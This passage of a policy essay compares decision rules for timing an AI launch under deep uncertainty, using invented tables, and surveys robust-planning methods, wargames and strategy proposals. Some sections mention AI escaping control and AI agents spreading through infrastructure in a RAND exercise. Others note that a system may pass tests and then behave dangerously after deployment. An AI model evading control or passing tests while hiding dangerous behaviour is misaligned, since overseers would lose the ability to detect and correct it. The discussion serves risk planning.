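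Maxmin expected utility uses such partial knowledge. The planner keeps every set of probabilities that seems reasonable, works out an option's expected value under each, and judges the option by the lowest value. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave the rule its standard form in 1989. Ellsberg's index becomes the same rule when ρ is 0.

Suppose the planner is unsure how likely it is that safety is unsolvable, and splits the remaining probability equally between the other two states. If the chance of "unsolvable" could be as high as 80%, the lowest expected values are 12 for proceeding, 23.5 for delaying and 30 for forgoing, so the planner forgoes. If the chance is at most 50%, the lowest expected values are 30, about 44 and 30, so the planner delays. The planner switches from delaying to forgoing when the upper limit rises above about 70%.

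Even a little confidence in a best guess can change the decision. If the planner's best guess is equal odds and the chance of "unsolvable" could reach 80%, Ellsberg's index favours delay when ρ, the planner's confidence in that guess, is above about 0.21.

Smooth ambiguity aversion, a later development in economics, takes all the reasonable probabilities into account instead of only the ones that give the lowest value. The score of an option is

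score = Σ μ(p) × φ(expected value under p)

Each p is one set of probabilities, and μ(p) is how much the planner trusts it. The function φ flattens as it rises, so a loss at the bottom matters more than an equal gain at the top. If φ is a straight line, the planner maximises expected value.

Suppose one expert puts the chance of "unsolvable" at 20% and another at 80%, the planner trusts them equally, and φ is the logarithm. Delaying has an expected value of 64 under the first expert's estimate and 23.5 under the second's. The planner values delaying as much as a guaranteed score of about 39, so prefers it to forgoing, which scores 30. A planner with a much stronger aversion to ambiguity would forgo, because the value of delaying would fall close to 23.5.

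Robust satisficing means choosing the option that achieves a result the planner considers good enough under the widest range of assumptions. A planner who needs an expected value of at least 40 should delay, because delaying achieves it as long as the chance of "unsolvable" is no more than about 56%. Proceeding achieves it only if that chance is no more than 33%, and forgoing never does. A planner satisfied with 25 should forgo instead, because forgoing guarantees 30 whatever the probabilities.

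### Changing the list of states

The table assumes that forgoing AI is safe, which is doubtful. We can add a state in which another disaster threatens that only advanced AI could avert, such as an engineered pandemic, with invented scores of 60 for proceeding, 20 for delaying and 0 for forgoing. The worst results are then 0 for proceeding, 10 for delaying and 0 for forgoing, so a planner who uses maximin switches from forgoing to delaying.

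| Rule | Choice with three states | Choice with the disaster added |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value with equal odds | Delay | Delay, by a narrow margin |
| Maximin | Forgo | Delay |
| Hurwicz's rule with α = 0.8 | Forgo | Delay |
| Minimax regret | Delay | Delay |
| Maxmin expected utility, disaster at 10% | Forgo | Forgo |

The last row gives the disaster a 10% chance and lets "unsolvable" take up to 80% of the remaining probability. The planner still chooses to forgo development because the rule can take account of how unlikely the disaster is. Under maximin, a disaster with a one-in-a-billion chance would change the choice just as much as one with a one-in-two chance. Supporters and opponents of a ban can therefore get the Maximin result they want by choosing whether to list the disaster.

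Ellsberg noticed that a rule that penalises ambiguity tends to favour the status quo, because people think they know its risks. He warned that this confidence may be self-deceptive if it comes from ignoring "some treacherous possibilities", a mistake that is also easy to make with the original table.

The results of assigning equal odds also depend on how the possibilities are listed. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves gives the example of a book that someone is about to take from a shelf. If the possibilities are "red" and "not red", equal odds give red a 50% chance, but if each possible colour is listed separately, the chance is much lower. Similarly, suppose the planner splits "safety is unsolvable" into five states, one for each reason it might be unsolvable. Equal odds across the resulting seven states put the expected value of delay at about 29, and forgoing becomes the best choice, even though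 the planner has learned nothing new about AI.

### Weaknesses of the rules

The main objection to maximin is that it ignores likelihood. It would forbid crossing a road to collect a prize, however large the prize or quiet the road. Its defenders can answer that maximin guarantees a minimum outcome without relying on anyone's forecasts, which is valuable when the forecasts are useless and the guaranteed outcome is good. But forgoing AI does not guarantee a good outcome once the possible states include other disasters.

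Hurwicz's rule has the same weakness, and it also ignores every result between an option's best and worst. The strongest argument for delay is its score of 75 when safety takes time, but that score could fall to 11 without changing which option the rule selects. The rule does make a planner's optimism explicit, so two officials who disagree can find out whether they hold different views about AI or only different attitudes to bad outcomes.

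Adding an option that nobody chooses can change how minimax regret ranks the other options. Suppose the planner could also race, which means launching even faster with public money, and that racing scores 140 if safety is easy and 0 otherwise. The largest regret from delaying rises to 60, because a planner who delayed could have had 140 instead of 80. The largest regret from proceeding stays at 55, and the largest from racing is 75. Proceeding now has the lowest of the three, so the planner proceeds instead of delaying.

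A defender of minimax regret can reply that only available options belong on the list, and that missing a real opportunity is a real loss. This is a fair answer when everyone agrees on which options are available. In AI policy they don't, since some people consider a global ban impossible and others consider it the obvious choice. Minimax regret is still useful for finding compromises, because few people will later have grounds to resent an option with low regret in every state.

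The difficulty with maxmin expected utility is deciding which probabilities count as reasonable. In the invented example, a planner who sets the upper limit for "unsolvable" at 69% delays development, while one who sets it at 72% forgoes it. No evidence could justify such a fine distinction. The best reply is that a single best guess is even more precise and so at least as arbitrary. Planners can also report the limit at which the choice changes. They then need to agree only on whether the chance of "unsolvable" could plausibly exceed 70%, which is easier than agreeing on its exact value.

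Smooth ambiguity aversion has no such cutoff, because it can give an extreme estimate a small weight instead of fully including or excluding it. People who cannot agree on probabilities may also disagree about how much to trust each expert, but rough weights are often enough. In the example with two experts, a planner using the logarithm would delay even if they trusted the pessimist's figure three times as much as the optimist's.

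Robust satisficing depends on what counts as good enough, and raising the standard from 25 to 40 changed the choice from forgoing to delaying. Its supporters can say that many decision-makers have a real standard to meet, such as a legal limit or a minimum chance of survival, but no such standard exists yet for transformative AI.

A single best guess has the opposite weakness, because it can hide important disagreement. Suppose one expert puts the chance of "unsolvable" at 10% and another puts it at 90%. Their average is 50%, the same as if both had said 50%. The planner delays based on this average. The second expert considers this a serious mistake, because at 90%, delaying has an expected value of about 17 and forgoing has 30. Bayesians can point out that a committee has to act on something and that an average at least uses everyone's information. But the committee can also publish the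 spread of opinion, see that the choice depends on who is right about one question, and fund research on that question.

### When no option comes out better

A very wide range of reasonable probabilities can leave a planner unable to rank any of the options. Suppose the most optimistic experts assign 90% to "easy", 5% to "solvable with time" and 5% to "unsolvable", the most pessimistic assign 10%, 10% and 80%, and others assign equal odds to all three. Proceeding has the highest expected value under the optimists' probabilities, delaying under equal odds, and forgoing under the pessimists' probabilities. A planner with no reason to trust one group over the others, or to focus on the worst estimate, has no basis for choosing among the three options.

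Philosophers call this problem cluelessness. Greaves distinguishes a harmless version from a troubling one. The harmless version concerns effects that nobody could foresee. Helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds, which may change which children they conceive and eventually produce a murderous dictator. These effects do not actually cancel out. Greaves compares them to a random walk, in which the average distance from the start grows with the number of steps. But for each way that helping could lead to a dictator, there is an equally plausible way that walking past could, so these effects do not change the expected value of helping.

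The troubling version, complex cluelessness, arises when people have systematic reasons to expect large benefits from each of two actions but no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that distributes bednets to protect children from malaria. Saving children's lives probably affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that this effect is good and that it is bad. The arguments aren't symmetric, so we can't assume that they cancel out.

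Greaves explores the idea that people in this position should hold a set of probability assignments instead of a single one, and she considers several ways to act on such a set. A permissive rule allows any option unless another has a higher expected value under every assignment in the set. A restrictive rule forbids any option that another beats under even one assignment, so with the range above it would forbid proceeding, delaying and forgoing alike. She also considers the possibility that it is indeterminate whether an option is permissible.

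The permissive rule is known as maximality. In *Maximal cluelessness*, Andreas Mogensen (2019) applies it to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. He concludes that if we care about the long run and acknowledge how uncertain it is, we lack a compelling decision theory that supports the movement's usual priorities. On this reasoning, giving to the bednet charity may be no better than giving to one that grants wishes to sick children.

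Anthony DiGiovanni extends the argument to AI. His main concern is unawareness, meaning that many important consequences have not occurred to anyone, so even the list of states is incomplete. *From Cluelessness to Clarity*, a forum essay replying to him, describes the case of an AI pause, which would give researchers and governments time to prepare. But reckless developers might ignore the pause, and responsible ones might stockpile unreleased systems and launch them all at once when it ended. Considering everyone's welfare over the whole future, DiGiovanni finds no justified reason to prefer pausing to continuing, or the reverse.

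The essay proposes comparing worst cases instead. But in the worst case someone launches a dangerous system with or without a pause, so the two options come out about equal. The essay also overstates how strict DiGiovanni's standard is. It says an option is better only if it wins in every scenario, whereas he requires it to win under every reasonable way of estimating the overall result. In the invented table, delay loses to proceeding if safety is easy. But if "easy" and "solvable with time" are equally likely, delay has an expected value at least 10 points higher, whatever the chance of "unsolvable". Maximality would then rule out proceeding, though the planner might still be unable to choose between delaying and forgoing.

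Another reply is that people should not hold sets of probabilities at all. Greaves grants that the orthodox Bayesian view may be correct, in which case each person settles on their own probabilities and acts on them. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, agrees that there is a deeper problem but thinks people should keep precise estimates and recognise that some are fragile, meaning that a little more information or thought could change them greatly. An official might put the chance that a pause helps at 55% and expect to revise it to 30% or 80% after a month's study. On Lewis's approach, the official can use the 55% estimate to decide what to do now, and also has a reason to commission the study.

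DiGiovanni would object that 55% is arbitrary if the evidence supports 45% equally well. He argues that having to choose does not give anyone a reason for the choice. This is a good answer to people who treat a forced guess as knowledge, but a weaker one to someone who wants the policy most likely to work and has no better way to find it than guessing.

The argument also depends on how broad the planner's goals are. DiGiovanni accepts that people can make justified decisions about familiar, local goals without knowing every consequence. A government that wants its citizens to survive the next 50 years, rather than to improve the whole future of the universe, can set aside many of the remote effects his argument relies on. It still has to judge whether a pause would mainly help safety research or mainly build up a stock of untested systems. Researchers can gather some evidence on this, for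 example by looking at what companies did during earlier delays.

Cluelessness about whether pausing or continuing would have better consequences is not a reason to continue by default. People in that position have to decide on other grounds, such as promises, rights or consent.

### Tiny probabilities of vast outcomes

Maximising expected value has a separate problem when the possible outcomes are enormous, because a large enough payoff can dominate the calculation however small its probability. Häggström cites an estimate of 10¹⁶ possible future people. On that estimate, a policy with a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing human extinction would save ten million lives in expectation, so it would count as ten times better than a policy certain to save a million people. Many philosophers consider this conclusion fanatical.

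Such calculations can also support opposite policies. Suppose an enthusiast believes that launching now has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a future worth a billion points on the invented table's scale. That adds 1,000 points to the expected value of proceeding, which outweighs everything else in the table. But if delay raised the chance to 1.1 in a million, it would add 1,100 points and come out ahead. No one can tell a one-in-a-million chance from 1.1 in a million, so the planner is again clueless about which policy is better.

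One way to avoid fanaticism is to ignore probabilities below some limit, as people do when they cross a road. The result then depends on how the planner divides up the risks. If 10,000 separate experiments each had a one-in-two-million chance of causing a catastrophe, a planner with a limit of one in a million would ignore every one of them, even though together they would carry a risk of about 0.5%. The planner can apply the limit to the whole programme instead, but then has to decide where the programme begins and ends.

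Another way to avoid fanaticism is to limit how good or bad an outcome can be. Even the best or worst outcome then carries little weight if it is improbable enough. But a planner already near the upper limit hardly cares whether billions more people live good lives. Some theorists find this worse than fanaticism and accept that tiny chances of enormous outcomes can decide the choice.

Maximin can let a remote catastrophe settle the choice, because it judges each option by its worst possible outcome, however unlikely. Maxmin expected utility can do the same. It scores each option by its lowest expected utility across all the probability distributions the planner considers reasonable, so a single distribution that gives a vast loss a small but sufficient chance determines the score.

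About half the researchers in the AI Impacts survey put the chance of disaster at 10% or more, so the case for taking launch risk seriously does not depend on tiny probabilities. Tiny probabilities come up when someone asks how much a single research project, donation or regulation would change the outcome, or argues for a very long delay because it might slightly improve the odds for an immense number of future people. A planner who distrusts such calculations can reject the argument for a very long delay and still refuse a launch with a 10% chance of killing everyone.

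## How can a plan be built to hold up across many futures?

Maximin, minimax regret and the other decision rules rank a fixed list of options. People who plan for drought, rising seas and war often start by changing the options. They look for futures in which a plan fails, then alter it until it fails in fewer of them. The plan is robust if it does acceptably well across a wide range of futures, even if some other plan would have done better in any given future.

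### Robust Decision Making

RAND researchers developed the best-known of these methods, Robust Decision Making. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes the method's aim as improving decisions rather than predictions. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes two ways in which planning around a forecast goes wrong: people cannot agree on the assumptions and do nothing, or they trust a forecast that turns out to be wrong and the plan fails.

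Robust Decision Making has five steps:

1. Analysts and the people affected list the uncertainties that nobody controls, the policy levers that somebody does control, the relationships that connect both to the results, and the measures of success.
2. The analysts build a computer model of those relationships and run each policy through hundreds or thousands of futures. Ten uncertainties with three values each already give 59,049 combinations, so they usually run a sample that covers the whole range.
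3. They mark the futures in which a policy misses its target and search for what those futures have in common.
4. They revise the policy to cope with those conditions and run it again.
5. They compare the remaining policies on every measure, such as cost and number of failures, and leave the final trade-off to the decision-makers.

The target is usually a minimum acceptable result, as in robust satisficing, or a limit on regret.

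Identifying the conditions that failures share reduces a mass of results to a description people can discuss. For example, a water plan might fail mostly when rainfall drops by more than a tenth and demand grows by more than a fifth. Analysts judge such a description by its coverage, the share of all failures it includes, and its density, the share of matching futures in which the plan fails. "Rainfall drops" on its own might cover nearly every failure but also include many futures in which the plan works well.

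Decision-makers consider probabilities only at the end, if at all, when they ask how likely a severe drought would have to be to justify a more expensive plan.

RAND analysts applied the method in the 2000s with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which serves a fast-growing area east of Los Angeles. The agency already had a long-term plan that relied on recycling more waste water and storing more water underground. The analysts simulated the plan in hundreds of futures and counted it as failing where the combined cost of water supply and shortages became too high. Most failures occurred when rainfall declined sharply, climate change cut imported supplies more than expected, and less rain soaked into the groundwater. When the analysts tested revisions, letting the agency update the plan as conditions changed prevented many of the failures, and early investment in efficient water use and storm-water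 capture prevented more.

Lempert illustrates the method with climate policy, using it to find a robust mix of carbon taxes and technology subsidies. A mix can hold up better than either policy alone because the two work under different conditions. A tax discourages pollution when cleaner technology is already available, while a subsidy helps when buyers are waiting for someone else to try the new technology first.

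The water agency's analysts had decades of rainfall records and well-tested models of how water moves, so their simulations were at least roughly right about the physical relationships. Nobody has a comparable model of how AI safety research lowers launch risk.

### Signposts, triggers and prepared next steps

A plan that can change needs rules for when to change. In the adaptive pathways approach, planners choose a first policy, work out the conditions under which it would stop meeting its goals, and prepare the policy that would replace it. They also choose signposts to monitor and triggers, the signpost readings at which they will act. London's long-term flood plan, Thames Estuary 2100, works this way. Officials monitor sea level and other indicators, and can upgrade or replace the Thames Barrier sooner if the sea rises faster than expected.

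The trigger has to come well before the point of failure because the next policy takes time to put in place:

trigger level = failure level − (yearly change × years needed to respond)

Suppose a barrier works for up to one metre of sea-level rise, the sea rises by one centimetre a year, and a new barrier takes 20 years to build. Construction must then begin by the time the sea has risen 80 centimetres. If the sea rises twice as fast, construction must begin by the time it has risen 60 centimetres.

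An earlier trigger gives more time but causes more false alarms. Mengesha warns that false alarms damage a system's credibility and create pressure to relax its standards, while missed alarms let harm build up unnoticed.

Information-gap analysis, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed, measures robustness by how wrong a best estimate can be before a plan fails. Suppose launch risk is 50% today, the best estimate is that safety research cuts the remaining risk by 10% a year, and the planner will accept a launch risk of at most 10%. A 20-year wait meets that limit if progress is at least 7.7% a year, while a 30-year wait meets it with progress as slow as 5.2%. The longer wait is therefore more robust to errors about research, though the planner also has to count the people who die during the extra decade. The method's main weakness is that it starts from a best estimate. If nobody has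 good reason to think progress is anywhere near 10%, a plan that tolerates moderate errors around that figure may still fail.

### An illustration for AI

The following example uses invented numbers to show how a stress test and a trigger might apply to a launch. It has four uncertainties, each with two possible values, which gives 16 futures.

| Uncertainty | Favourable value | Unfavourable value |
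|---|---|---|
| Launch risk today | 5% | 40% |
| Yearly fall in launch risk during a pause | 20% | 5% |
| Rival developers | Respect the pause | Launch after two years |
| Safety tests | Show the true risk | Show a fifth of the true risk |

A policy fails in any future where someone launches transformative AI when the true risk is above 10%. The second measure is the average wait before launch, because people die of other causes in the meantime.

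The planner starts with three policies: launching now, pausing for ten years and then launching, and an adaptive policy that begins with testing. Under the adaptive policy, the planner launches if the tests put the risk at 10% or less and otherwise switches to the ten-year pause. The test result is the signpost and 10% is the trigger. The last row of the table is a revision the planner adds after seeing the other results.

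| Policy (invented numbers) | Failures in 16 futures | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 8 | None |
| Pause for ten years | 6 | 6 years |
| Test, then pause for ten years if the risk looks too high | 7 | 1.5 years |
| Test, then pause until the risk looks low enough | 6 | 2.4 years |

Launching now fails whenever the risk starts at 40%. The fixed pause prevents two of those eight failures, in the futures where rivals respect it and safety research is fast. It also makes people wait in the eight futures where the risk starts at only 5%. Testing first avoids that needless wait but prevents only one failure. When the tests are misleading, a 40% risk looks like 8%, so the planner launches.

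The adaptive policy also fails in a future where the tests are accurate and rivals cooperate, because research is so slow that the risk is still 24% when the ten years are up. The revised policy continues the pause until the measured risk is 10% or less, which takes 28 years in that future and seven years if research is fast.

In all six remaining failures, the risk starts at 40%, and the tests are misleading, rivals ignore the pause, or both. Every future with a 40% starting risk and misleading tests fails, and these make up four of the six. Better tests alone would reduce the failures to four, and so would a pause that rivals respected. Doing both would eliminate all six, so a planner with these results would have reason to spend money on both.

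The 16 futures may not be equally likely, so these counts are not probabilities. The fixed pause and the revised policy fail in the same number of futures, but not in the same ones. When the risk is high and rivals cooperate, the fixed pause is safer if the tests mislead and research is fast, while the revised policy is safer if the tests are accurate and research is slow. Officials choosing between them on safety grounds therefore need to compare only the probabilities of those two cases.

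### What researchers have done for AI

Proposals from 2023 and 2026 would apply this kind of exploratory modelling to AI at full scale. The 2023 outline describes a simulation in which governments, companies, civil-society groups and users each follow their own rules. Analysts would use it to search for good policies and then find the conditions under which those policies fail. The 2026 proposal is for open-source software that generates tens of thousands of scenarios, possibly with a consultancy to adapt it for policy institutes. The software would cover questions such as what to do if China blockades Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made.

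Neither proposal reports results. No published study appears to have used a tested model to run policies for transformative AI through thousands of futures and measure the conditions under which they fail. Claims that a particular AI policy is robust therefore rely on argument rather than on the kind of stress test that water agencies use.

Mengesha finds that the published safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already use triggers, which are capability levels that call for stronger safeguards. But each company's triggers apply only within that company and treat each type of hazard separately. They do not cover a case such as a model that copies itself out of a company's control but fails to improve itself. Everyone would be unsure how dangerous the model was, and several companies and governments would have to respond together, possibly without knowing one another's plans.

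Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans stating what would trigger a response, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. Organisations with good plans could gain access to public computing resources or government contracts. Organisations might also post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act when their own triggers were met.

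Part of the case for the registry comes from experiments on climate cooperation, in which players can avoid a shared disaster if together they contribute enough. Cooperation collapses when they don't know how much is enough. For AI, the registry would reduce only the uncertainty about how others would respond, and the uncertainty about how much is enough would remain. Mengesha also expects companies to resist the registry, because a written trigger limits their freedom to respond to competition.

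RAND has explored AI crises through its "Day After AGI" games, in which participants usually play senior US officials who must advise the president. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, describe two-hour sessions with 10 to 16 participants. They argue that games are useful when analysts do not yet know which factors matter or how they are related.

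Smith and colleagues ran their scenario four times. It begins with a massive cyberattack from an unknown source. A week later in game time, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control are responsible and are spreading through the world's digital infrastructure. Players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread this far. They wanted faster ways to analyse AI systems, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed response plan written before the crisis.

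*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports six runs of an exercise about a race to AGI. In the scenario, China plans to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months, and then an American company says it has reached AGI and asks for government support. Participants who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the lead to reach an understanding with China.

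The exercise with the most reported participants involved 119 people over ten sessions. In its scenario, a virus designed with AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants put biological surveillance and early warning at the top of their list of needs. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises, one each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in which 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members.

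These exercises can show which uncertainties change people's advice, such as who caused an incident, whether an early lead would last and how much time remains. Those uncertainties belong on the list made in the first step of a Robust Decision Making study. The exercises cannot show how often a policy would fail, because the organisers choose the crisis. That choice also influences the advice, since participants in a pandemic exercise are likely to want better disease surveillance afterwards.

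### Radical Optionality and AGI Rideout

Two strategies published in April 2026 are designed to work in many futures without a forecast of which one will happen. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now while quickly building the ability to regulate well later. They think building this ability takes years, so a government that waits until the danger is obvious will be too late.

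In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, published by RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) focus on war between states. They argue that an all-out race to AGI is dangerous for the United States, and propose a strategy that neither tries to win the race nor restricts the pace of progress. The strategy draws on the Cold War, when the nuclear rivalry stabilised because each superpower could survive a first strike and hit back, so neither gained much by attacking first. Similarly, a country that could withstand a rival's lead in AI would have less reason to rush or to attack the rival.

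The table lists the main measures. The last column assumes that AI progress levels off and transformative AI never arrives.

| Measure | Where it helps most | Cost if the worry is unfounded |
|---|---|---|
| *Radical Optionality*: reporting, transparency and audits | Companies find dangers before the public does | Some paperwork and a risk to trade secrets |
| *Radical Optionality*: whistleblower protection | A company hides a danger | Some frivolous lawsuits |
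| *Radical Optionality*: more government experts and model testing | Officials have to act at short notice | Salaries for staff with too little to do |
| *Radical Optionality*: security standards for AI companies | A foreign state tries to steal a powerful model | Security spending, though it still protects ordinary secrets |
| *AGI Rideout*: a more resilient AI ecosystem | A rival tries to disrupt American AI | Spending on backups, though they still help in ordinary cyberattacks |
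| *AGI Rideout*: ways to counter an adversary's military AI | A rival gains powerful AI weapons first | Unneeded weapons, which might also alarm the rival |

Winter and Bullock also recommend sharing information between allied governments, writing rules that take effect only when a stated condition is met, and not overriding American state laws before a federal policy exists to replace them. They say these measures would help whether the US government runs a huge AGI project or tries to keep AI development decentralised.

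The direct costs look small. Winter and Bullock say that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would essentially have required about five companies to each send an email every few months. They accept that most of their measures would be redundant if AI progress stalled, but argue that the spending is justified a thousand times over even with a 95% chance that it is wasted.

To check that claim, suppose a $1 billion programme has a 5% chance of working. It must be worth $20 trillion when it works to repay its cost a thousand times over on average. If each life is valued at $1 million, that is equivalent to saving 20 million people, or to cutting the risk of human extinction by a quarter of a percentage point. A very good testing agency might achieve that, but it is far from obvious that a minor reporting rule would. Supporters of many other projects could make the same claim, so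 governments would still have to choose between projects, and the argument does not support measures that might increase the danger.

*Radical Optionality* is weakest in futures where the danger arrives soon. Winter and Bullock oppose a moratorium on its merits and consider it politically unrealistic. If a company were about to launch a system with a 40% risk of catastrophe, better reporting might reveal the problem, but someone would still need the authority and the will to stop the launch. The strategy therefore depends on governments having time to act on what they learn.

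Critics may also worry that a government with more power over AI will use it badly. Winter and Bullock reply that their measures mostly provide information and expertise, and that elected bodies can supervise the agencies. They also leave wider emergency powers off their list because of this danger. That makes abuse less likely but leaves the government with fewer ways to stop a launch at short notice.

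The resilience strategy in *AGI Rideout* helps most when the danger comes from a hostile state. It would be much less useful against a superintelligence that escaped its developers' control, since a country resilient enough to survive a cyberattack might not survive an opponent far more capable than any human government. The strategy could still slow a dangerous race by making countries less afraid of coming second.

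Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* comes closer to an adaptive pathway because it includes a trigger. The government would set a threshold at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If companies crossed it, they would have incentives to move resources from the most dangerous research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI.

### Objections to robust planning

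Choosing which futures to test is a judgement that can change the result, just as splitting one possibility into several can change a calculation based on equal odds. Suppose an analyst divides the rivals' launch after two years in the illustration into launches after one, two and three years. The revised policy now fails in 44% of 32 futures instead of 38% of the original set, although nobody has learned anything new. The best response is to focus more on when the policy fails than on how many futures it fails in. In both versions, it fails when launch risk is high and either the tests are misleading or rivals don't cooperate. Opponents can also add their own futures to the list, which is easier than persuading everyone to accept a single forecast.

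The model may also leave out something important. The illustration ignores nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which makes its 28-year pause look safer than it would be. If other dangers had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the chance of a catastrophe before launch would be about 25%. Running more futures through the same model would not fix this. The Castle Bravo designers could have tested thousands of combinations of bomb materials and still missed the lithium reaction, because their model left it out.

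Defenders can reply that a single forecast also depends on a model, usually a less visible one. Analysts can use several models, invite critics to look for omissions, and favour general resources, such as skilled staff and secure communications, that would help in emergencies nobody anticipated. But if every policy institute used the same software, they would probably all make the same mistakes.

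Speed is a more serious problem for AI than for flood defence. When a capability grows by doubling, the trigger has to be set at a fraction of the dangerous level:

trigger level = danger level × 2^(−response time / doubling time)

If a dangerous capability doubles every six months and a government needs two years to impose a pause, the trigger for the pause must be set at one-sixteenth of the dangerous level. A warning that early would be hard to tell from a false alarm. If preparation cut the response time to three months, the trigger could be set at about 70% of the dangerous level. This is a strong argument for building government capacity in advance, but a trigger only works if outsiders can measure the capability, and companies and states have reasons to hide their progress.

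A trigger written into law can also go out of date. Winter and Bullock cite SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure leaves out earlier research, so costs fell less than it suggests, but the bill still would not have applied to a model it was meant to cover. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update such definitions, which is quicker than amending the law but gives unelected officials more power.

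Nobody can revise a strategy after extinction. A water agency that underestimates a drought can ration water, build another reservoir and know more next time. Smith and colleagues expect American policy on AGI to develop mainly through crises, which works only if the country survives the first serious one. Mengesha recognises this problem and wants institutions to learn before a disaster where possible, for instance through drills based on the filed plans.

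Planners can also put their triggers before any irreversible step. They could begin with limited uses they can withdraw, and treat a near miss as a reason to stop. This protects against dangers that appear early, but much less against a system that behaves well in tests and limited trials and becomes dangerous only after a full launch. In the illustration, every policy that relies on tests fails when the tests are misleading, and even the fixed ten-year pause succeeds only if safety research is fast and rivals cooperate.

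## What is waiting worth when evidence is still arriving?

Bostrom's launch-date formula leaves out option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known. In the formula, safety research lowers launch risk at a known rate, so nothing the planner learns along the way can change the date. But a few years of testing might show that a system is safe enough to launch, or that nobody should ever launch it, so a planner who expects to learn more has another reason to wait.

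In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher asked when to develop a natural area if nobody yet knows how much people will value it. A government that delays a dam can still build it next year, but it cannot get the valley back after flooding it. If better information about the valley is on its way, building now gives up the chance to use it. The expected benefits of building should therefore exceed the costs by enough to make up for that loss, even if the planner does not mind risk. Claude Henry reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*.

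### A launch with a test on the way

In this invented example, never launching scores 0, a safe launch scores +100 and an unsafe launch scores −200. The system has a 70% chance of being safe. Waiting shrinks every score by a tenth, roughly the share of people who would die during a four-year delay at the death rate in Bostrom's model. A planner who waits can use a test that passes 90% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones. The planner then launches only if the system passes.

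| Choice (invented scores) | Calculation | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 | 10 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then launch | 0.7 × 90 − 0.3 × 180 | 9 |
| Wait for the test | 0.7 × 0.9 × 90 − 0.3 × 0.2 × 180 | 45.9 |
| Wait and learn the truth | 0.7 × 90 | 63 |

Waiting without learning anything is slightly worse than launching now. Waiting for the test is more than four times as good, because the planner avoids most of the bad launches and still gets most of the good ones.

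The example also shows that launching immediately requires more confidence in the system's safety when evidence is still arriving. If no information is coming, launching now is better than never launching once the chance that the system is safe exceeds 67%. If the test is coming, launching now is the best choice only if that chance exceeds about 90%. If waiting would reveal whether the system is safe, the chance has to exceed 95%.

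Information has option value only if it could change the decision. Someone who is 95% sure that the system is safe would launch even after a failed test, since most failures, or close to most, would be false alarms. For that person, waiting for the test would delay the launch with no benefit.

### Waiting can be irreversible too

Arrow and Fisher's valley is still there after a year's delay, but people who die while transformative AI is delayed cannot benefit from a later launch. The example accounts for this loss by reducing the scores, but it leaves out the possibility that the pause never ends.

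If waiting turns into a permanent pause with probability q, and a permanent pause scores 0, then waiting for the test is worth (1 − q) × 45.9. Launching now is better once q exceeds about 78%. If the test were perfectly accurate, that threshold would be 84%.

These limits are high because the example treats a world without transformative AI as no worse than a failed test. Suppose that world is much more dangerous, perhaps because of engineered pandemics, so that a safe launch is worth +150 compared with never launching and an unsafe one −150. Launching now then scores 60 and waiting for the test scores about 77. A 22% chance that the pause becomes permanent is enough to make launching now better. People who agree about the tests may therefore still disagree about pausing because they disagree about how bad a world without transformative AI would be.

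Bostrom worries that a single body in control of the timing could postpone the launch endlessly. He compares this to a swimmer who balks at the cold water. A society that has agreed to launch on a certain date may decide "not today" each time the date arrives. Nobody has measured how likely this is, but a planner can make it less likely by setting an end date for the pause or stating in advance what evidence would end it.

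### Learning as time passes

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a technology that spreads through the economy gradually instead of in a single launch. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. If that happens, some sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back. For example, the paper suggests that schools might be unable to give up AI chatbots even after it became clear that the chatbots harmed learning.

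Society learns only by waiting in this model. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming, whether or not anyone uses the technology. A sector should switch when

extra output this year > yearly chance of disaster × chance of being stuck × total loss if stuck

In their numerical example, there is a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous, in which case the disaster takes 20 years on average to appear. Half the sectors that had adopted the technology would then be unable to switch back, and each year they would cause damage worth one to five times their output. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still coming falls from 20% to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%.

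The least dangerous sectors should switch first, and adoption should speed up as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology raises growth from 2% a year to 2.6%, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%. Acemoglu and Lensman call it surprising that a better technology should spread more slowly. They explain that a more capable technology also does more damage when people misuse it. Also, when future output is growing quickly, a short delay loses only a small part of the total benefit.

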